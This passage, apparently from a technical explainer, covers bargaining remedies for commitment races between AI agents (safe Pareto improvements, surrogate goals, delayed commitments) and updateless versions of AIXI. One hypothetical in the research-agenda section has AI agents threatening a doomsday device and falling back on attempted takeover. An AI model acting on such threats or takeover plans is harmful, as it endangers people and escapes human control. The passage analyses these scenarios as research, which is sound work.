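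An agent could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it finds the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have added this exception, but both might leave it out because they reason that an opponent who knew about it would demand more.

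Conditional commitments work without a shared prior, but the agents must aim for the same equilibrium. They must also make these commitments before binding themselves unconditionally, since a driver who has thrown out his steering wheel can no longer make his choice depend on the other driver's. If only Alice makes a conditional commitment in the prisoner's dilemma, she loses nothing, because her program defects as she would have done anyway. In Chicken, an agent who is alone in making one must still swerve or crash when the opponent is bound to dare.

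### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky's method of sometimes refusing an unfair demand, so that making it doesn't pay, works even if the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting 10. Bob thinks Alice's fair share is 4.5, and she demands 6. He accepts with a probability just under 4.5/6, or 0.75. In general, he divides what he thinks she should get by what she asks for:

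| Alice demands | Bob accepts with probability just under | Alice expects just under | Bob expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If she asks for 4.5, he always accepts. She gains nothing by asking for more, but if she asks for 6 because she honestly believes it is fair, they still reach agreement about three times in four, so on average they lose about a quarter of the pie.

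They would lose all of it if each refused outright anything less than they thought was fair. Bob would reject any demand above 4.5, Alice would reject any share below 6, and both would get nothing. The LessWrong wiki's entry *ultimatum game* notes that two agents with this policy get nothing even if one thinks the fair amount is $5 and the other thinks it is $4.99. Under partial refusal, a demand of 4.6 against a fair share of 4.5 would be rejected only about once in 45 times.

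In another of Yudkowsky's proposals, each side starts from its opening position and makes a series of offers that get steadily worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other side. Suppose that for every 1 either side gives up, the other also loses 0.1. Alice starts at 6 for herself and 4 for Bob, while Bob starts at 4.5 for her and 5.5 for himself. Their offers meet when she gets about 4.33 and he gets about 3.83, and the rest is wasted. If she had started by demanding 7, she would have got about 4.22, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

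DiGiovanni objects that an agent may prefer to stay out of this procedure. In his example, a ruthless AI called Clippy is confident that a kinder AI called Friendly will back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly knows that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard.

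He also questions whether partial refusal deters someone who doesn't take it into account. Bob's policy deters Alice from demanding 6 only if she chooses her demand in response to it. But Bob chose his policy without responding to hers, because he was afraid of being exploited, and she may have done the same. If she has committed to demanding 6 without considering his policy, he gets 3 on average by refusing a quarter of the time, whereas he would have got 4 by always accepting.

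Partial refusal handles timing better than conditional commitments do, because Bob responds to a demand of 6 the same way no matter when Alice committed to it. The agents also don't need to share a standard of fairness, although they lose more the further apart their standards are. But Bob needs to know what Alice stands to gain to work out the right probability of refusing. If only Bob uses the policy, he loses 1 against an Alice who can't be deterred, but it protects him from one who can be.

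It is less clear how two updateless agents would arrive at this policy. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* says that they seem to fall into "precommitment warfare", in which neither has an obvious way to commit first, and that nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can agree in advance to make a fight less damaging instead of trying to prevent it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe* Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it.

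The word "safe" matters because agents may disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who expects a crash in a game of Chicken would welcome an offer to settle it by tossing a coin. But if Alice and Bob each expect to dare while the other swerves, both will reject the offer.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an improvement that both should accept. In their version of Chicken, Bob has a third option, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0 whatever she does. He would never choose it, because swerving is always better for him. Before driving, however, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they will then act as follows:

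| Alice writes, Bob writes | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What they do under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: crash 5 times in 12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

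Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement makes daring no more tempting than before. In both games, Alice should dare only if she thinks Bob is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. If the agreement had raised only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, she would have dared whenever she thought he was more than 3/5 likely to swerve, and crashes would have become more common.

The argument assumes that people never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if only the scaling of the payoffs differs. The second assumption, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, seems reasonable for programs that calculate expected utilities, but less so for people, who may care about a payoff of exactly 0 or resent having to pay each other.

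The method also needs some value that the players weren't already going to get, such as the 8 from conceding. It finds no improvement in the earlier version of Chicken, where the drivers' payoffs add up to 0 whenever at least one of them swerves (0 each if both do, or 1 for a lone darer and −1 for the other), and no lottery or payment between them can raise that total. Those outcomes are already efficient, so a rescaling must leave their payoffs unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including the −10 for a crash. To get round this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on what they write down. Improvements then exist in almost every game except those in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

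#### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether agents that have beliefs about one another, and maximise expected utility by them, would choose to use safe Pareto improvements. In their model, a player can wrap its usual program, the default, inside another that renegotiates:

1. The program checks whether the opponent's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the default program plays as usual.
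2. If it does, the program works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, each plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise each does what its default would have done.

In the scheduling example, the defaults choose slots 1 and 2, so nobody meets. If both programs propose slot 3 whenever this happens, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

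DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if a player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate, it never expects to lose by renegotiating. The result improves if both programs renegotiate and make the same proposal, and otherwise stays the same.

But Alice wants slot 1 as the fallback and Bob wants slot 2, so they may move their quarrel to the choice of improvement. The paper's main theorem partly solves this problem. The programs now announce whole sets of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts, and then pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions, each player is willing to use a certain kind of these programs, and if both do, each gets at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling game and −1 in the earlier version of Chicken, where it is what a driver gets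 by giving in.

In Chicken, this guarantee is far better than −10 but worse than the 0 the players would get if both swerved. A fallback worth 0 would be risky to offer, because Bob gets −1 by giving in to Alice and would hold out if that led to 0. With a fallback worth −1, he gains nothing by holding out. The guarantee also can't be raised in general, because there are always beliefs under which the players do no better.

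#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each program can read the other's code exactly and that the players submit their programs independently. The players must also be certain that opponents won't respond to their extra offers by becoming less generous. These are strong assumptions for agents in a commitment race, where one side often hopes to influence the other by moving first.

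In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published DiGiovanni's research agenda, which lists them among the open problems. The centre's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without independent commitments, but the centre has not checked this precisely. DiGiovanni also identifies a flaw in the 2024 algorithm: it offers the fallback even to opponents who have started to bargain harder, which gives them an incentive to do so. The offer should probably be conditional, but DiGiovanni says this repair still needs a formal check.

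Another difficulty is that having a fallback may encourage agents to make more reckless demands. In an example from the agenda, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50 per cent, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. If they can't agree, both fall back on trying to take over without the device. This is better for both of them than doomsday, but the second agent might have demanded only 60 per cent if it hadn't known about the fallback. The first agent then has good reason to refuse it. DiGiovanni therefore wants agents to make the same demands they would have made if the other side had refused the fallback, but it is unsettled whether this is enough.

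Timing matters most for a version that uses surrogate goals. An agent builds a successor that cares about some new, otherwise unimportant thing slightly more than about the agent's original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing. If the threat is carried out, little of value is lost. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because any demands it has already set were set without having to fear for the new goal.

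The main advantage of safe Pareto improvements over the other remedies is that agents don't have to agree about who would have won or what is fair. But agents must have them in place before making commitments that rule them out. If only one agent is willing to renegotiate, both play their defaults, so the willing agent loses nothing, provided that its willingness doesn't make others more aggressive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, a February workshop on how AI companies might make such agreements more likely led to calls for more conceptual work. Accordingly, the agenda's main recommendation to companies is to avoid closing off the option.

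### A delay before commitments bind

Under a protocol called Boomerang, an agent that throws out its steering wheel gets one chance to catch it. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one arrived. The main steps are:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, which does not bind it until a fixed period has passed.
2. Before the deadline, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. It reveals the decision only after the deadline.
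3. The decision may depend on what another agent decided, but only if the other agent's deadline came first.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice commits to daring one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Here, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice can't make her decision depend on his, because her deadline comes first, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves. He might still refuse to withdraw and hope that she withdraws, but a conditional withdrawal is safer and also lets him dare if she does.

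The delay could easily start a second race. If Alice could prove before the deadline that she was going to keep her commitment, Bob would have to respond to that, so each would hurry to announce a final decision. The decisions are sealed to prevent this. Anyone who learns an agent's decision early can also cancel its commitment, so telling an opponent is dangerous. The only race left should be the one to register first. But an agent could still get around this protection by announcing its decision publicly and paying a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it, so that the agent never learns the code that would prove what was inside.

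An additional rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose swerving costs Bob 20 and daring alone earns Alice 10. Bob might offer to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she withdraws. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. If she lets her decision depend on whether he later keeps this promise, both do better.

Agents can use Boomerang without having similar beliefs, but they must accept the same record of who came first. Someone must set the system up and persuade everyone to use it before a race begins. An agent that uses it alone is at a disadvantage, because an opponent who commits elsewhere is bound at once while the agent's commitment is still tentative.

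Boomerang also orders commitments chronologically, whereas the races that worry Kokotajlo and Dai depend on who predicts whom. If Bob can predict before the game what Alice will register, he may give in even though neither of them has published anything. The protocol seems better suited to companies or governments that learn of each other's commitments by reading them.

### The claim that races are easy to solve

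*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, relied on agents refusing to simulate one another until they had committed. Their commitments might still overlap a little, so the post also proposed a rule to keep the damage small.

Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. After the first step, both have 49 per cent. Each is then 2 points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, and so on. The shares settle at 47 per cent, because 49 minus half the 4-point shortfall is 47. Without the further punishment, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk to itself, on the chance that its opponent had asked for only 30.

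Under this rule, the two agents lose 6 per cent of the pie between them. The loss grows quickly with the overlap. If each demands 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent, and if each demands 67 per cent, nothing is left. The rule therefore works well only if the agents already have similar expectations about what the other will demand. The post assumed that superintelligent agents would understand their own and each other's biases well enough for these expectations to match closely.

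Its author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author estimated a 75 per cent chance that the solution works, because agents might accidentally imagine one another accurately while deciding what to commit to. The more serious flaw described earlier, that committing blindly pays if enough agents yield to those who do it, emerged three days later. The author no longer claimed that resisting another agent's influence is easy, only that the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. That weaker claim is plausible, but it concerns what happens after a race rather than how to prevent one.

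### Whether capable agents will work it out

Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a good remedy without help. One reason for optimism is that such agents should be able to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's code. The agents don't need an unusual decision theory for this. An agent that uses causal decision theory can also submit a conditional program, because its program causally affects what the other program does.

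DiGiovanni argues that this skill doesn't carry over to commitment races. He distinguishes what he calls collective action problems, where the agents agree on an outcome they would all prefer and need only a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, where they want different outcomes. Greater ability helps with collective action problems because the obstacle is technical. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent, who may be just as able and has reason to resist.

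He also doesn't expect all capable agents to converge on one way of bargaining. In most subjects, some methods of reasoning are more effective than others, and good reasoners tend to find them. But how well a bargaining method works depends on the opponents. In the earlier version of Chicken, always daring works better than always yielding if more than about 82 per cent of opponents back down. An agent whose opponents have backed down 95 per cent of the time will learn to dare, and one whose opponents have backed down half the time will learn to yield. Both have learned correctly from experience, but two agents of the first kind will crash when they meet. Following the same decision theory wouldn't prevent this, since they might still disagree about which evidence matters or model the situation differently.

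DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness can prevent some foolish commitments. If Alice's demand conflicts with Bob's only because she never thought of a fairer solution, open-minded updatelessness lets her correct the oversight. But if both agents refuse to let their demands depend on what the other has demanded, they are back to choosing simultaneously in Chicken, and the outcome again depends on their priors.

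The case for optimism is still fairly strong. More kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so fair demands are less risky, and DiGiovanni thinks capable agents will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being prompted. He is hopeful but not certain, partly because agents may have to bargain over high stakes long before they are as capable as the optimists assume. An early AI system, or the people who build it, might make a crude commitment that its more capable successors can't undo. For example, developers who forbid an AI ever to change its values without human approval might unintentionally prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve one. The research agenda reports that current AI models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background. This evidence is anecdotal and may not apply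 to much more capable systems, but the concern here is that early systems could make such a mistake.

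## Giving AIXI an updateless rule: what has to change

The agents in the examples so far had hand-picked priors over two or three possibilities, whereas AIXI's universal prior covers every computable environment. A UDT-AIXI is an agent that follows the updateless rule under a universal prior. If it is built in the obvious way, by keeping AIXI's prior and having the agent choose its whole policy before the first cycle, it behaves exactly like AIXI.

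### Choosing the whole policy gives AIXI back

At the start, the expected total reward of a policy π over a lifetime of *m* cycles is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{e_{1:m}}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,(r_1+\cdots+r_m)$$

Here ξ is AIXI's mixture of environments, and each action *a<sub>k</sub>* is the one that π assigns to the history before cycle *k*. An updateless AIXI would pick the policy with the highest *V*(π). Ordinary AIXI picks one action at a time, by beliefs conditional on its history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write AIXI's optimal policy in both forms. The two agree for the following reason:

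1. Take any history *h* that π reaches with positive probability. Write ξ(*h*) for the probability of the percepts in *h*, given the actions in *h*.
2. Split the sum into the courses of events that begin with *h* and those that don't:

$$V(\pi)=A+\xi(h)\,\big[\,R(h)+V(\pi\,|\,h)\,\big]$$

3. *A* is the contribution of everything that doesn't begin with *h*, and *R*(*h*) is the reward already collected in *h*. *V*(π | *h*) is the expected reward still to come, given *h*, which is what AIXI maximises when it updates.
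4. Let π′ be a policy that differs from π only in what it does from *h* onwards. *A* is the same for both, because an environment's percepts in other histories depend only on the actions taken in those histories. ξ(*h*) and *R*(*h*) are also the same. Therefore

$$V(\pi')-V(\pi)=\xi(h)\,\big[\,V(\pi'\,|\,h)-V(\pi\,|\,h)\,\big]$$

If π is the best policy at the start, the left-hand side can't be positive, so the bracket on the right can't be either. This means no other continuation from *h* is better, even by the updated beliefs. Conversely, AIXI's calculation works backwards from the last cycle and arrives at the highest possible *V*(π). The two agents can therefore differ only in how they break ties and in what they would do after histories they never reach.

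In the toy AIXI described earlier, two programs remain after the first percept: a four-bit one that rewards pressing left and a five-bit one that rewards pressing right. When the policy is judged from the start, pressing left after that percept adds 1/16 to its value and pressing right adds 1/32. When AIXI updates, it divides both numbers by 3/32, the total weight of the remaining programs, and gets 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing both by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so pressing left is better either way.

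The argument assumes that the agent doesn't value future rewards differently as time passes. Suppose that in each cycle an agent cares only about rewards in that cycle and the next. In cycle 2 it can take a reward of 1 or wait and get 3 in cycle 3. During cycle 1 it plans to take the 1, because it doesn't yet care about cycle 3, but in cycle 2 it would rather wait. Choosing a whole policy at the start would hold this agent to its first plan. AIXI adds up its rewards until a fixed final cycle, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an agent with a fixed lifetime is time consistent.

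They also prove a closely related result about causal decision theory. A causal agent predicts its next percept by imagining that something outside the world sets its action. Its prediction is the same whether it imagines this only for its next action or for its whole future policy, because an action set from outside is not evidence about anything that came before it.

### Environments that respond to the policy

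Counterfactual mugging conflicts with step 4, because changing what the policy does after tails should change *A*, which includes Omega's payment after heads. AIXI's programs can't make that payment depend on AIXI's policy, so AIXI can only be uncertain about whether Omega pays. Suppose that, given heads, its prior assigns probability *g* to programs in which Omega pays the $10,000 and 1 − *g* to programs in which Omega pays nothing. A policy of paying after tails is then worth 5,000*g* − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000*g*, so refusing is better by $50 whatever *g* is.

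Predictors don't always cause this difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds out what was in the opaque box after it chooses, so an ordinary program can read the choice and return $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. AIXI could learn this program by playing repeatedly, since its payoffs are correct even though its causal order is wrong. In a single game, AIXI's choice depends on the weight of such programs relative to those in which the box's contents don't depend on the choice.

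A designer who wants the agent to pay Omega must therefore include policy-dependent environments, whose behaviour can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. Each program now has access to the policy as well as to the actions. A policy may be an infinitely long table, so a program doesn't read all of it, but looks up individual entries as it runs. A program for Nesov's problem tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the program looks up what the policy does when Omega asks for money after tails, and returns $10,000 if the entry is "pay". The agent then chooses

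$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V_{\nu}(\pi)$$

where *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π) is the expected reward of π in environment ν when ν can look up entries in π. In Nesov's problem, switching from refusing to paying now raises *A* from 0 to 5,000 and lowers the rest of the sum by 50. The formula is a version of UDT1.1 in which the agent finds out what a policy leads to by plugging it into each program, with no need for Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition.

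Learning from experience wouldn't necessarily lead an agent to this policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* studies value-based agents, which learn how much reward each action tends to bring, in problems like Newcomb's. It shows that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. Paying Omega isn't ratifiable, because an agent that has seen tails saves $100 by refusing if its policy, and with it Omega's prediction, stays the same. A value-based learner therefore can't settle on paying, even if it plays many rounds in an environment where payers end up richer.

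Ordinary environments can also represent the problem if the agent gives up averaging over a single prior. This approach comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of environments and prepares for the worst one. The set contains one environment for each policy that Omega might predict. If the agent acts against the prediction built into its environment, it receives an infinite imaginary reward, so the worst environment is never one where the agent might contradict the prediction.

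| Policy | Omega predicts "pay" | Omega predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4,950 | Infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays because its worst case if it pays, 4,950, is better than its worst case if it refuses. But an agent that prepares for the worst is more cautious than one that maximises expected utility. The infinite reward serves only to rule out wrong predictions.

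### Finding the agent inside the world

A formula with policy-dependent environments still requires someone to mark where each environment depends on the policy. Dai's agent has no such marks and must work out which parts of the world depend on its choice. AIXI, which is outside its environments, does not have to do this.

A world can depend on the agent without explicitly calling its program. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's program translated into another programming language. The predictor's output matches the agent's because of a mathematical fact about the two programs, not because a signal passes between them. LessWrong writers call this an ambient dependence. Two AIXI agents playing the prisoner's dilemma miss this kind of dependence. Each knows that its action doesn't influence the other's move, so each defects.

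In a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov sketched a UDT-AIXI that would take such dependences into account. It has a universal prior over world programs and chooses a whole strategy instead of updating. Like AIXI, it receives reward through one of its observation channels. It counts reward only in worlds that contain it, which it finds by checking whether the world's history would differ if it followed a different strategy. Nesov expected writing this up properly to be straightforward.

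Other participants had doubts, including one who had recently tried to write up such an agent and given up. He said a UDT-AIXI would probably be uncomputable, as AIXI is, and asked how such an agent could find itself inside a computable universe. Nesov replied that the objection took AIXI too literally. He wanted a definition of what a given agent should do, which can be useful even if no agent can calculate all of it.

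A more serious objection questioned whether anything is left to optimise. Once the world programs and a utility function over their histories are fixed, each program runs in only one way, and that run already includes the agent's choice. Nesov answered that an agent can't find out what it will do just by studying physics, because its own deliberation helps determine what it does. His critic then asked what happens when someone outside evaluates the decision, already knowing what the agent chooses. Comparing that choice with the alternatives means assuming something false, and anything follows from a falsehood, a difficulty Schwarz later raised about FDT. Nesov said that such comparisons make sense only from the inside, before the decision is known, but he didn't give a formal rule for them.

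He also noticed that his sketch doesn't specify how much a world is worth when it contains several copies of the agent that follow the same strategy but see different things and receive different rewards. Suppose the agent might be in a world with one copy of itself or a world with ten, each with probability 1/2. Pressing left gives 5 to the single copy in the first world, and pressing right gives 1 to each of the ten copies in the second. If we add up the copies' rewards in each world, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 5. If we average them, left is still worth 2.5 but right is worth only 0.5. Nesov suspected that the idea of reward might stop making sense here. UDT avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a utility function over whole histories of the world, but someone has to supply that function.

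### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) supplies much of the missing mathematics. Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier defined a measure of intelligence on which AIXI gets the highest score. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, the post that preceded Kosoy's definition, explains that the idea of a maximally intelligent agent depends on the decision theory. Kosoy therefore set out to score agents by UDT's standards and to treat them as physical parts of the universe.

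Kosoy's definition starts by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Every statement in a formal system begins with probability 1/2, as if a separate coin toss decided whether it was true. She then rules out every combination of tosses that leads to a contradiction through a proof of length *D* or less. Suppose there are only two statements, *A* and *B*, and a short proof shows that *A* implies *B*. Of the four combinations, only "*A* true, *B* false" is contradictory. *A* is true in one of the remaining three and *B* in two, so their probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3.

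The value of a decision is the expected utility given that the agent's algorithm produces it, calculated with the largest *D* at which the system can't yet prove that the algorithm does something else. Kosoy uses this limit to answer the objection that anything follows from a falsehood. A short proof may show that output 0 earns one amount and output 1 another, while proving which output the algorithm gives takes a much longer one. Stopping between the two gives both options sensible values. When a commenter asked whether stopping there might cause other problems, Kosoy replied that it gives the right answer in simple examples.

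The agent also needs some idea of what it is, so Kosoy gives it an innate model *N* of the universe with the agent in it. *N* might describe a computer that runs the agent's program and has sensors whose readings *N* leaves open. Each hypothesis *H* about the universe then receives the weight

$$QS(H)=2^{-L(H)}\left(1-e^{-T(H)/\tau}\right)$$

where *L*(*H*) is its length in bits, *T*(*H*) is how long it remains compatible with *N*, and τ is roughly how long the designer expects *N* to hold. With τ at 100 time steps, a hypothesis that agrees with *N* for 300 steps keeps 95 per cent of its usual weight, and one that agrees for only 10 steps keeps less than 10 per cent.

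The score of an agent with program *Q*<sub>0</sub> is

$$I(Q_0)=\mathbb{E}_{QS}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\max}\big[\,U(Y(H))\;\big|\;Q(Y(H))=Q_0\,\big]\Big]$$

*Y*(*H*) is the history of the universe according to *H*, *U* is its utility, and *Q* gives the agent's program in that history. The inner expectation estimates how good the history would be if the agent's program were *Q*<sub>0</sub>, with the analysis cut off before it can prove that the program is something else. The outer expectation averages these estimates over all hypotheses. Kosoy keeps the two expectations separate because a single conditional expectation would treat the agent's program as evidence about which universe is real, as in evidential decision theory. She suggests thinking of the score as the value of a decision by a programmer who asks, "what should I program into my robot?"

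Other things being equal, the program with the highest score pays Omega, because a universe in which the coin landed heads keeps its weight and what happens there depends mathematically on the program. But Kosoy admits that the method fails if the agent exists only in the universe where the coin landed tails, because *N* assumes that the agent exists. She therefore calls the framework "partially updated". The best program also has no simple formula, unlike AIXI, because the agent's calculations now happen inside the universe and take time.

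The agent can also lose its grounds for trusting its own reasoning if its innate model is wrong. For example, the model might describe the agent as a human brain, down to its particles, and the agent might discover early on that it is really a much rougher simulation. Kosoy later proposed a version in which *N* describes only an idealised setting where nothing can interfere with the agent. This version evaluates utility in a separate physical universe, drawn from the unmodified universal prior, and connects the two only through mathematical reasoning about the agent's program. The designer must then define a utility function for every computable universe, including those that don't obviously contain anything the agent cares about.

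### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change. Their *joint AIXI* treats its own actions as part of the sequence it is trying to predict, as though the laws that produce its percepts also produced its behaviour. Its prior is a universal mixture over sequences of actions and percepts together, and its prediction of the next percept is

$$\xi^{U}(e_t\,|\,h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\;\nu_i(e_t\,|\,h\,a_t)$$

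The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* now depend on the action *a<sub>t</sub>*, so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave that action a high probability. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory.

The effect appears in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Suppose the agent considers two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, its opponent cooperates and the agent cooperates with probability 0.9. Under the second, its opponent defects and the agent cooperates with probability 0.1.

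| | Weight of the first hypothesis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI cooperates | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Joint AIXI defects | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| AIXI cooperates | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AIXI defects | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Joint AIXI cooperates and AIXI defects. AIXI treats its action as an input from outside, so choosing it doesn't change the weights.

Joint AIXI may predict badly because its actions come from a calculation that is harder than anything in its own hypotheses, so none of them generates the sequence it has to learn. Wyeth and Hutter can guarantee little about those actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. Even in a simple environment, which returns a reward of 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0, there are series of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct series of rewards falls towards zero. AIXI's usual mixture can't fail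 in this way, since it always gives the correct rewards at least a fixed positive probability.

The problem arises partly because some hypotheses may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the designer rescales them to add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat it.

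The paper on joint AIXI mentions UDT only as a more extreme departure from AIXI and does not pursue it. It examines the most direct way to make AIXI part of its world, which it describes as neglected by other researchers. Joint AIXI would not pay Omega after the coin lands tails, because it conditions on its history and none of its later actions can earn the payment for heads.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea much further. Its agents also predict their actions and percepts together, and their hypotheses can include other agents like themselves. This is possible because they use reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The universal prior gives these agents reason to expect similar agents to behave alike, because a world containing two similar agents has a shorter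 description than one containing two unrelated agents. They can therefore cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma without reading its code. But they revise their beliefs as they observe more, so they too would keep their $100 after the coin lands tails.

### Conditioning on a whole policy

An evidential agent could instead treat its whole policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues study agents whose environment has a hidden state *s*, which can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. They define three ways for such an agent to predict its next percept from a history *h*:

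- An *action-evidential* agent conditions on its next action, using μ(*e<sub>t</sub>* | *h*, *a<sub>t</sub>*).
- A *policy-evidential* agent conditions on everything it plans to do until the end of its life, using μ(*e<sub>t</sub>* | *h*, π<sub>*t*:*m*</sub>).
- A *causal* agent imagines setting its action from outside, so the action tells it nothing about *s*.

The two evidential agents act differently in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent may meet a kitten, which is pleasant to stroke. Beforehand, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Both evidential agents refuse to stroke the kitten, since wanting to would be a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent knows from the beginning that it wouldn't stroke a kitten if it met one, so it concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't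 reach this conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues also wrote a program to work out what each agent does in two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
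|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Indifferent to looking, takes both |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't stroke | No doctor, doesn't stroke | Sees the doctor, strokes |

The causal agent signs the contract only if it can do so before the prediction. Both evidential agents avoid looking into the box because they know they would take both boxes once they saw what was inside. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking, because its best policy is to take one box whatever it sees.

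Everitt and colleagues define the policy-evidential agent as conditioning on the event that its actual history will be consistent with its policy. This is narrower than updating on "the kind of agent I am", their summary of its reasoning, which makes the agent sound very close to UDT1.1. In counterfactual mugging, the narrower condition isn't enough to make the agent pay.

Suppose the agent initially thinks Omega is equally likely to have predicted "pay" or "refuse", and that it is itself equally likely to pay or refuse if the coin lands tails. Its action after tails almost always matches the prediction. If the agent conditions on a policy of paying, it rules out every history in which the coin lands tails and it refuses. Those histories had a total probability of 1/4. All the histories with heads remain, and their total probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but among them Omega is still as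 likely to have predicted "refuse" as "pay".

| Policy | Probability of heads | Expected payoff after heads | Payoff after tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2/3 | 5,000 | −100 | 3,300 |
| Refuse | 2/3 | 5,000 | 0 | 3,333 |

Refusing to pay has the higher expected reward. A history in which the coin lands heads can't conflict with a policy about tails, so conditioning on the policy tells the agent nothing about Omega's prediction in that case. It also makes heads look more likely than it is, because the agent has fewer opportunities to break its policy after heads. To favor paying, the agent would have to condition on being someone who pays when asked, a fact about the hidden state that holds however the coin lands. Even that wouldn't be enough under Everitt and colleagues' definition, which requires the policy's action to be the best one after every history. After tails, the best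 action given the agent's updated beliefs is to keep the money.

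## Where the construction breaks: self-reference, randomness and the choice among equilibria

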